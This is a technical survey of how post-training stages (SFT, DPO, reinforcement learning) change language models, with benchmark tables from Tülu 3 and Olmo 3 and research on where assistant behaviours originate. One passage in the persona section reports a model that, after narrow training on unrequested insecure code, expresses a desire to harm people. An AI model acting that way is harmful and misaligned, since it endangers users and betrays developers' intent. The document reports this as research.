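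The same two models scored only 52 and 60 percent on IFEval, and their length-controlled win rates were 24.0 and 7.7 percent. Unlike the 2023 copies, which had an assistant's manner without its ability, these models had the ability but much less of the manner. Imitation can evidently transfer either manner or ability, depending on what the demonstrations contain and what the base model can already do.

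The demonstrations had changed in several ways at once. They showed the working as well as the answer, and developers could discard many wrong ones automatically. For example, Olmo 3's SFT set for reasoning keeps answers to format instructions only if they pass a program's check. The set also has about 2.27 million examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, which is short for a reasoning trace, that would be 15 times the most data Gudibande and colleagues used.

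Distillation may now transfer knowledge too. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scores 77.8 on MMLU, compared with 85.4 for Qwen 3 8B. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Qwen's use of its largest model as a teacher, but they report no experiment that isolates this cause.

### Tülu 3 after each stage

Tülu 3 trains Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The Allen Institute for AI released the model from each stage, so anyone can compare the stages. The table gives scores in percent for three model sizes, with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate in the last column.

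| Tülu 3 model | MMLU | MATH | IFEval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, after SFT | 65.9 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 42.0 | 81.1 | 33.5 |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 43.7 | 82.4 | 34.5 |
| 70B, after SFT | 78.9 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 26.3 |
| 70B, after DPO | 83.3 | 62.3 | 82.6 | 49.6 |
| 70B, after reinforcement learning | 83.1 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 49.8 |
| 405B, after SFT | 84.4 | 63.4 | 82.4 | 30.4 |
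| 405B, after DPO | 86.6 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 49.8 |
| 405B, after reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 67.3 | 86.0 | 51.4 |

DPO raised the win rate by 19 to 23 points at every size, far more than it raised MMLU. It also raised MATH by about 10 points in the two smaller models. A program scores MATH by comparing the final answer with the known one, so a friendlier tone or more bold text can't raise that score, though they might please the judge that decides the win rate. The pairs may have taught a habit that helps with maths, such as writing out more steps. In the 405B model, however, DPO lowered the MATH score.

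DPO also lowered the 8B model's average on six safety tests from 93.1 to 87.2 percent and its score on the programming test HumanEval by about two points.

Reinforcement learning changed much less. An answer earned 10 points if a program found it correct and nothing otherwise, and the training requests covered school maths, competition maths and format instructions. The gains were mostly in those areas: the 8B model's score on GSM8K rose from 84.3 to 87.6, and the 405B model gained 7.4 points on MATH. Win rates rose by less than two points, as one would expect when the reward depends only on correctness. Adding a reward model's scores to the checkable reward made the results noisier and lowered GSM8K scores.

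Small differences in the table deserve caution. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeated measurements of one model had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, but only 0.2 or 0.3 on MMLU and MATH. Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B model from many saved versions because it did well on MATH and IFEval, so some of its gain of 1.7 points on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval may be luck.

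IFEval scores also call for caution, because the team trained for the test's 25 kinds of instruction in all three stages. Removing the SFT set's synthetic data for instruction-following, maths and code lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6 percent.

Changing the base model had a larger effect on maths scores than either later stage. With the same SFT data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had seen more maths in pre-training, scored 56.4, higher than the 70B Llama model.

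The recipe has already worked on one other base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute applied it to OLMo 2, whose pre-training data is public, and extended the final stage of reinforcement learning.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

Olmo 3 also has public pre-training data. Its Think models write a long reasoning trace before each answer, which the scoring programs remove before scoring the answer. These models all scored above 92 percent on MATH, so the table uses AIME 2025, a harder maths competition. The table also includes IFBench, whose instructions are less familiar than IFEval's.

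| Olmo 3 Think model | MMLU | AIME 2025 | IFEval | IFBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, after SFT | 74.9 | 57.6 | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| 7B, after DPO | 74.8 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 77.8 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B, after SFT | 85.3 | 66.2 | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| 32B, after DPO | 85.2 | 70.7 | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| 32B, after reinforcement learning | 85.4 | 72.5 | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
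| 32B, after longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) | 86.4 | 78.1 | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

DPO again raised the win rate and the maths score, this time without changing the MMLU score. It also made both models slightly worse at following precise instructions. A judge comparing two whole answers may miss a broken word limit, and no judge or program specifically checked these pairs for such errors.

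Reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss. It raised the smaller model's IFEval score by 12 points and the larger model's by 8, and it raised both models' IFBench scores by 13. The team had trained on instructions from IFEval and from a training set made for IFBench, so these gains were on the kinds of tasks that the training rewarded.

The last two rows show the larger model before and after the team extended training from 750 steps to 2,300. Its checkable skills kept improving, with IFBench rising by another 20 points and AIME by almost 6. But its win rate fell back to exactly where it had been after SFT, wiping out the gain from preference training.

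Chat requests scored by a language model made up about a fifth of the reinforcement learning data, so the reward partly covered conversation. The team had also removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so nothing in the objective kept the policy close to the style it had after DPO. Ettinger and colleagues report the drop but don't establish its cause.

### Why a pair can teach more than its better answer

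After SFT, training the Olmo 3 model further on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B made it worse. The same answers helped when the team paired each one with an answer from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, and used DPO to train Olmo 3 to prefer the larger model's answer. The team built 200,000 such pairs without a judge, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better answer.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is better than what it already writes and even if SFT on the better one would harm it.

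In their simplest test, which concerned only style, the researchers trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers with fixed numbers of bold section headings, then counted how many headings each copy wrote. The original model averaged 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
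| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

No answer in the preference pairs had more than three headings, yet the trained model wrote 81 headings, turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs train the model toward more headings but contain no information about where to stop. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the number because it gave the model an amount to copy.

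The training updates explain the difference. For a request *x* with preferred answer *y*₊ and rejected answer *y*₋, SFT on the better answer moves the model's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y₊ | x)

while a simple preference loss moves them in the direction

∇ log π(y₊ | x) − ∇ log π(y₋ | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that raises the log probability of an answer fastest. Features that both answers share appear in both terms and largely cancel. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in 60 percent of its answers, while 40 percent of the preferred answers and 10 percent of the rejected ones do so. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers lowers its rate of checking toward 40 percent, but training on the pairs raises it above 60 percent.

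Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker one. Let α₀, α₊ and α₋ measure how closely the parameters of the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher point in the correct direction, with 1 meaning perfectly. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if

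(α₊ − α₋)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The left side is the useful signal. It depends on the gap between the teachers, however weak both are, and it vanishes as the student becomes perfect. The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points toward mistakes the student already makes. It is usually close to zero when there are many parameters and the teachers are chosen at random. Language models that learned from similar web text may share more of their mistakes, so the proof is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. Even in the simple case, training has to stop before the student absorbs the teachers' errors.

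The researchers then replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs from small Qwen models and trained the 8B model again from the SFT stage.

| Preference data | MMLU | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 67.4 | 39.9 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 69.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
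| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 69.8 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

Pairs from two small models thus worked as well as answers from much larger models with labels from GPT-4o. This saves money, since Geng and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. The final training runs for the 8B model took about 860 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $2 an hour, not counting the many earlier experiments.

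The MATH scores are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they look. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, twice the score of the model it helped train, so the gain could be ordinary learning from a better solver. GSM8K provides stronger evidence because Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 66.2 there, and preference pairs that favored its answers still raised the stronger Tülu model from 76.0 to 79.8.

The AlpacaEval column shows the same overshoot as the headings. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8, but the model trained to prefer its answers scores 36.1. Larger models differ from smaller ones in both accuracy and polish, and training exaggerates both differences. AlpacaEval corrects only for length, so it can't separate the two.

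Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected answers grew to about half a point on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But the Tülu model got worse when trained on pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter model's answer was preferred to one from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During that training, both the preferred and rejected answers became less probable. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, making the rejected one less probable also suppresses good behaviour.

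Olmo 3's pairs are a less extreme case than most of these experiments because Qwen 3 32B was no weaker than the model being trained. Qwen scored 70.9 on AIME 2025, while Olmo 3 32B scored 66.2 after SFT. The Olmo 3 result shows that answers can still help as half of a preference pair when they no longer help as demonstrations, but it doesn't show that a weak teacher is enough.

### Stages depend on their order

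Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gained more when it followed DPO than when it followed SFT directly, so the rows of the stage tables don't measure what each method can do by itself. In the Tülu 3 experiments, a model that skipped DPO eventually earned as much reward on its GSM8K training problems, but it drifted further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger DPO model usually gave better results on new problems.

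So part of the gain in a reinforcement learning row may come from the DPO stage before it. The gain from DPO likewise depends on SFT, since a model that had already learned everything in the preferred answers would gain less from them.

Scores also depend on the random seed. Lambert and colleagues ran the SFT stage of the 70B model with three seeds, and its average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. They then applied DPO to the best run, which raised the average by 3.6 points, only one point more than the gap between the best and worst SFT runs.

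### Borrowed answers, borrowed style

These pipelines are open, but existing assistants wrote much of their data. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the answers to most of the synthetic requests and labelled the preference pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs, and another 100,000 demonstrations came from real conversations with GPT-4. Olmo 3 Think learned its reasoning from DeepSeek R1 and another open model, QwQ-32B. Qwen 3 32B then supplied the preferred answers and judged chat responses during reinforcement learning. On his blog Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, describes the Think and Instruct recipes as distilled from leading open and closed models.

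One Tülu 3 experiment suggests how much of the model's style came from GPT-4 conversations. Removing them from the SFT data lowered the SFT model's win rate from 12.4 to 7.5 percent, while its MATH score stayed at about 31.5 and its MMLU score fell by one point. But this also removed requests from real users, so the loss of GPT-4's style may not explain the whole drop.

Imitation can also transfer refusals. Gudibande and colleagues' models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did, although nobody had written safety demonstrations for them. As a result, the models became less toxic as the amount of imitation data increased.

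The Olmo 3 team removed examples that mentioned other developers or had excessive repetition or Chinese political values in the reasoning. They also added 290 examples about Olmo's own identity. Such filters stop a model from claiming to be another developer's, but they would not remove a favourite opening or a habit of closing with a summary.

Preference pairs may pass on less of a model's stylistic habits than demonstrations do. If a large and a small Qwen model both tend to end with a summary, the habit appears in both answers and mostly cancels out. If only the large model does it, training reinforces the habit along with the better reasoning.

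Changing the judge seems to have little effect on test scores. When Lambert and colleagues labelled the same 10,000 requests with five different models, the average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. A developer could therefore replace GPT-4o with an open model as judge, but these averages don't show whether the assistants would sound different.

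## Deciding whether a behaviour came from pre-training or fine-tuning

In Gudibande and colleagues' imitation study, a LLaMA base model rarely added a summary paragraph, but it often did so after training on ChatGPT's answers. The base model could already write summaries, though, and a prompt with a few example answers ending in summaries would probably have produced many more, so the increase alone doesn't show that fine-tuning created the habit.

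Whether a behaviour "came from" pre-training depends on which of three questions one asks:

- Could the base model do it at all, given the best prompt or fine-tuning anyone can find?
- How much information does it take to bring the behaviour out?
- How often does the base model do it unprompted?

For the summaries, the answers are yes, very little, and rarely. Someone who cares about the first question will credit pre-training, while someone who cares about the last will credit fine-tuning, even if they agree on every fact. *LIMA* claims that knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pre-training, which it calls the superficial alignment hypothesis. Much of the dispute over this hypothesis is about which question matters.

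### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a small set of examples is enough, as *LIMA* had suggested. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples and measured school maths, programming, IFEval and questions that require combining two facts. The scores roughly followed a power law:

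P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Every tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be about 1.6, so a model that scored 20 percent after 100 examples would score 32 percent after 1,000 and 50 percent after 10,000. The law can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent. The law also fitted instruction-following less well than the other tasks.

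The researchers had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers Llama 3 8B gave before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. The demonstrations all broke a problem into smaller questions before giving the final result. Errors in this format had nearly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling, so the model learned the style faster than it improved at reasoning.

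The team also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 demonstrations from *LIMA* and another on 1,000 demonstrations of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which copy's answers were better. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA copy | Accuracy, task copy | Judge preferred LIMA copy | Judge preferred task copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.2 |
| Questions combining two facts | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

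On maths, the judge strongly preferred the copy that made far more mistakes. This weakens the original case for the hypothesis, which relied on which answers people and GPT-4 preferred.

In a further experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after the model's training data ended, and compared the base model with a version already fine-tuned to answer two-step questions about older facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

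| Model and question | Before | After training on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct question | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Fine-tuned model, direct question | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Base model, two-step question | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Fine-tuned model, two-step question | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning can add facts, since it raised the base model's score on direct questions from 8 to 65 percent. The table only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. Training on the events raised the base model's direct score by 57 points and the fine-tuned model's by 49, so the fine-tuned model was already ahead before this training. It was, however, better at using a fact supplied in the prompt, which raised its two-step score by 44 points, compared with 22 for the base model.

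### Changing only the output layer

Another way to test the hypothesis is to restrict which part of the model can change. A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*, and its output layer, a matrix *W*, converts *h* into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W h

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze everything in Llama 2 except the output layer, W, and trained a correction, ΔW, so that (W + ΔW) h gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as Llama 2 Chat, the developer's tuned version. The correction can change which token the model picks, but not how the earlier layers process the text. They call whatever it recovers "superficial knowledge", which the table gives as percentages.

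| Model | School maths | TruthfulQA | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 34 | 66 |
| 7B base with new output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0 |
| 7B Chat | 23.0 | 68 | 0 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 23 | 80 |
| 13B base with new output layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 |
| 13B Chat | 32.4 | 71 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues report that the new output layer recovered the whole safety gain and, on average, 58 percent of the gain in maths and 78 percent of the gain on TruthfulQA.

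In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen. The base model added up the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. Llama 2 Chat gave the right total, $694.

The example shows a problem with the word "superficial". A different opening led the model to work in steps, so a change of style improved the reasoning. A purely stylistic habit might also depend on earlier layers, which this method can't change. The experiment therefore measures how much of the tuning fits into one layer, which isn't quite the same as how much of it is style. The researchers also trained the layer on questions from the same four collections they used for testing, so it may do less well on other kinds of request.

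As in Lin and colleagues' comparison, the base and Chat models differed most at the start of an answer, here in roughly the first ten tokens. The new layer removed nearly all of this early difference, but more of the difference remained later in the answer.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

The number of examples and the number of changed layers are hard to compare. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring both in bits, using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task.

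A task T consists of a set of requests, the probability of each request, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over the requests. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model's weights, θ, without counting their length, the definition becomes

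C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solved school maths problems without a language model would presumably be very long. With a good model, it might need only a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis claims that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small, even at a fairly high score.

The researchers built three kinds of program. One stores a prompt, another stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, and the third stores a set of extra weights called an adapter. The model itself compresses the stored text, so text that it predicts well takes up little space. A program's length doesn't count standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

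Some programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the pre-trained Olmo 3 32B's score on school maths to 72.2 percent. Without a program, the three pre-trained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent.

The team also compared Olmo 3 7B's IFEval scores at different stages of training. With random weights, the best program scored 26.6 percent, probably because even gibberish can satisfy a rule such as a ban on commas. With the pre-trained model, the best program scored 68.5 percent, but it was about 25 million bits long, or 3 megabytes. With the post-trained model, making the program longer than 10,000 bits, or about 1 kilobyte, had little effect on the score.

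Pre-training therefore made a high score possible, and post-training let the model reach it with almost no further instructions. The pre-trained checkpoint seems to come from before mid-training, so mid-training may have caused some of the change.

### Does the definition settle the dispute?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue, in reply to Raghavendra's team, that a claim about how easily a model adapts has to specify a target score. A model may need little information to reach 70 percent but a great deal to reach 95 percent. On school maths, for example, a program of about 150 kilobytes brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs scored hardly any better. A score that keeps rising with more examples is therefore compatible with Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the hypothesis.

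This reply succeeds partly because it changes the claim. *LIMA* predicted that a small set of examples would be sufficient, whereas the new version compares a program's length with the length the task would need without a model. Olmo 3 7B's pre-training text was about 24 terabytes, so almost any fine-tuning set looks small by comparison. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled threshold for a "small" program or a "high" score, so they report the whole curve. The curve is useful, but without a threshold it's hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis.

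Their reply to Chen's team is more convincing. When they trained only Olmo 3 7B's output layer on school maths, the resulting program was long and its accuracy low compared with other methods. They see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single linear layer can extract it. An ability that can't be recovered by training the output layer alone may still be easy to bring out with a prompt.

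No procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program for every task, so all the reported lengths are upper bounds. The researchers also can't measure how complex a task would be without any model. Olmo 3's developers had included training data for both IFEval and school maths in post-training, which could explain part of the difference between the stages.

The IFEval programs also relied on a post-trained model. IFEval has no training set, so the team had Olmo 3 32B Thinking write answers and kept the correct ones, which gave 37,000 examples. The 68.5 percent therefore measures what the pre-trained model could learn from a capable assistant's answers. Answers written by people might have given a different result.

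### Grammar and word choice

Unlike these tests, Reinhart and colleagues' *Do LLMs write like humans?*, summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), deals directly with the style of ordinary prose. The researchers gave models the first 500 words of a human text, had them write the next 500, and counted 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric.

Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. The second half of "The company cut its prices, attracting new customers" is one example. The models used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used the words "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

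*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar move towards formal, impersonal prose. Compared with essays people wrote themselves, essays they wrote with a language model had half as many pronouns, 14 percent more nouns and 33 percent more adjectives. Even when told to edit as little as possible, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent. Human revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 percent.

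These figures compare tuned models with people, so they don't show whether tuning caused the difference. A base model might overuse participial clauses too, because pre-training text contains a lot of formal writing. The table shows three invented results for a feature, in uses per 1,000 words.

| People | Base model | Tuned model | Likely origin of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | Post-training |
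| 3 | 9 | 9 | Pre-training |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | Both |

A feature becomes unusually common after tuning only in the first pattern. Juzek and Ward's counts of "underscore" come closest to that pattern, with the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B using the word far more often than the base version. The participial clauses and nominalisations need the same comparison between base and tuned versions before anyone can attribute them to tuning.

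Even two passages by the same person differ in their grammar. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) allows for this natural variation by dividing the average difference between model and human text by the standard error of the differences between consecutive passages of human text. The same scale would help show whether a base model's small departure from human style is large enough to matter.

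### A character learned in pre-training

Formal grammar, frequent lists and a helpful tone often occur together, possibly because post-training selects a character instead of adjusting each feature separately. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view on Anthropic's alignment blog. To predict text well, a base model has to learn how many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems write and behave. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the Assistant before post-training as pure roleplay.

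In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like an update of probabilities:

P(character | training answers) ∝ P(training answers | character) × P(character)

Suppose a base model gives a 90 percent chance that the Assistant is an earnest expert and a 10 percent chance that it is sarcastic. If the sarcastic character is 20 times as likely as the expert to give a particular training answer, training on that one answer raises the chance that the Assistant is sarcastic from 10 to 69 percent. Other sarcastic habits then become more likely, even if no training answer contained them. Marks and colleagues think this strict version of the account is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

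The best evidence for the persona explanation comes from experiments with narrow training. In one, a model trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it began to express a desire to harm people. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona explanation is that adding insecure code unasked suggests a malicious writer, while supplying it on request doesn't.

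Evidence from inside the models also suggests that some behaviour originates in pre-training. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. *The Assistant Axis* found a direction for the assistant persona in base models too. However, features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so these studies could underestimate how much post-training adds.

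Some behaviour fits the account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself again. Few people write like that. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model that lacks the ability to portray a coherent character well. This may be true, but if any unnatural behaviour can count as a poor portrayal, very little could disprove the account.

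Geng and colleagues' model that wrote 81 headings per answer is harder to attribute to one stage. The base model had certainly learned how to write a heading, but preference training made it use headings more heavily than probably any text it saw in pre-training.

Marks and colleagues also describe a comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base model. Each model was given a user's message that offers two tasks, to be chosen by a coin flip, and stops just before the result. One task is a probability problem, which Claude prefers, and the other is a request to help poison a city's water. The tuned model continued with the result that selects the probability problem 88 percent of the time and the result that selects the poisoning request 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

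The bias therefore came from post-training, and it affected text in the user's turn, where the Assistant isn't the one speaking. This is hard to explain by the Assistant's character alone. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. They also expect more post-training to make it easier for a language model to learn behaviour that no character in the pre-training text showed.

### Reward models inherit preferences

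Pre-training can also influence an assistant through the reward model, which starts out as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

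The same developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to "Freedom". Across 54 questions, Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

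To check that the starting model was responsible, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others after that many pairs.

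The starting models had already been through instruction tuning, which could have caused the difference. But the researchers found the same pattern in the next-token probabilities of the purely pre-trained versions, so it probably came from pre-training. One-word answers are a narrow test, and a policy trained on ordinary conversations might show the difference less clearly.

Comparing a model before and after each training stage shows when a behaviour appeared, but doesn't always show where it came from. For example, an assistant may start to write more about freedom after preference training even though the preference data is neutral, because the reward model has that leaning from its own pre-training.

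### Attributing one behaviour

Suppose an assistant often ends its replies with an offer of more help, such as "Would you like me to draft that email?" The following steps would help a developer find out whether this behaviour came from pre-training or from later training.

1. Define the behaviour and count it. The developer writes a rule for what counts as an offer, then applies it to the assistant's replies and to human replies to the same requests. If people make such offers equally often, the assistant may simply be reproducing a common human habit.

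2. Count it in the base model. The requests should go into several plain templates without example answers, using the same sampling settings as for the assistant. Outputs that continue the question instead of answering it need a separate count, because a model that doesn't answer has no opportunity to make an offer.

3. Give the base model most of an answer. The developer supplies the assistant's replies with the final offer removed and checks whether the base model adds one. If it often does, the earlier part of the reply already leads to the offer, and post-training may have mainly changed how replies begin.

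4. Look for the smallest effective intervention. The developer tries a short description in the prompt, then three examples, then 100 demonstrations, then thousands, and records the rate each time. If a few hundred bytes are enough, the base model already had the ability. If they aren't, the result is less informative, since a better prompt might still exist.

5. Fine-tune without the behaviour. The developer deletes every offer from a set of demonstrations and trains the base model on what remains. If the new model makes offers more often than the base model did, it can't have copied them from the demonstrations. They may belong to a helpful character that the training selected, as the persona account would predict.

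6. Compare the checkpoints from each stage. If the rate jumps at preference training, the developer can repeat that stage without the suspected pairs or with a different reward model. A change that depends on the reward model may still go back to pre-training, as it did with "Love" and "Freedom".

7. Exchange the base models. The developer applies the same post-training data to two base models, and a second dataset to both as well. If the training uses a reward model, it has to be the same one throughout, or the exchange changes two things at once.

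The table shows invented results for the last step, as the percentage of replies that end with an offer.

| Base model | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 62 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 15 |

Changing the dataset changes the rate of offers by about 55 percentage points, while changing the base model changes it by 7 or 8, so dataset A is the main cause of the difference. If Model 2 instead made offers in 15 percent of replies with either dataset, the habit would depend on having both Model 1 and dataset A, and it would make no sense to attribute separate shares of it to pre-training and fine-tuning.

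Even if the base model often shows the behaviour, its training text may include chatbot conversations or instruction data. If offers of help are common in that text, the habit came from pre-training in this model but may have started in the post-training of an earlier one. Researchers can test this by searching the pre-training data for such conversations if the developer has published it. Otherwise, they can compare base models from before and after chatbots became common, although those models will also differ in many other ways.
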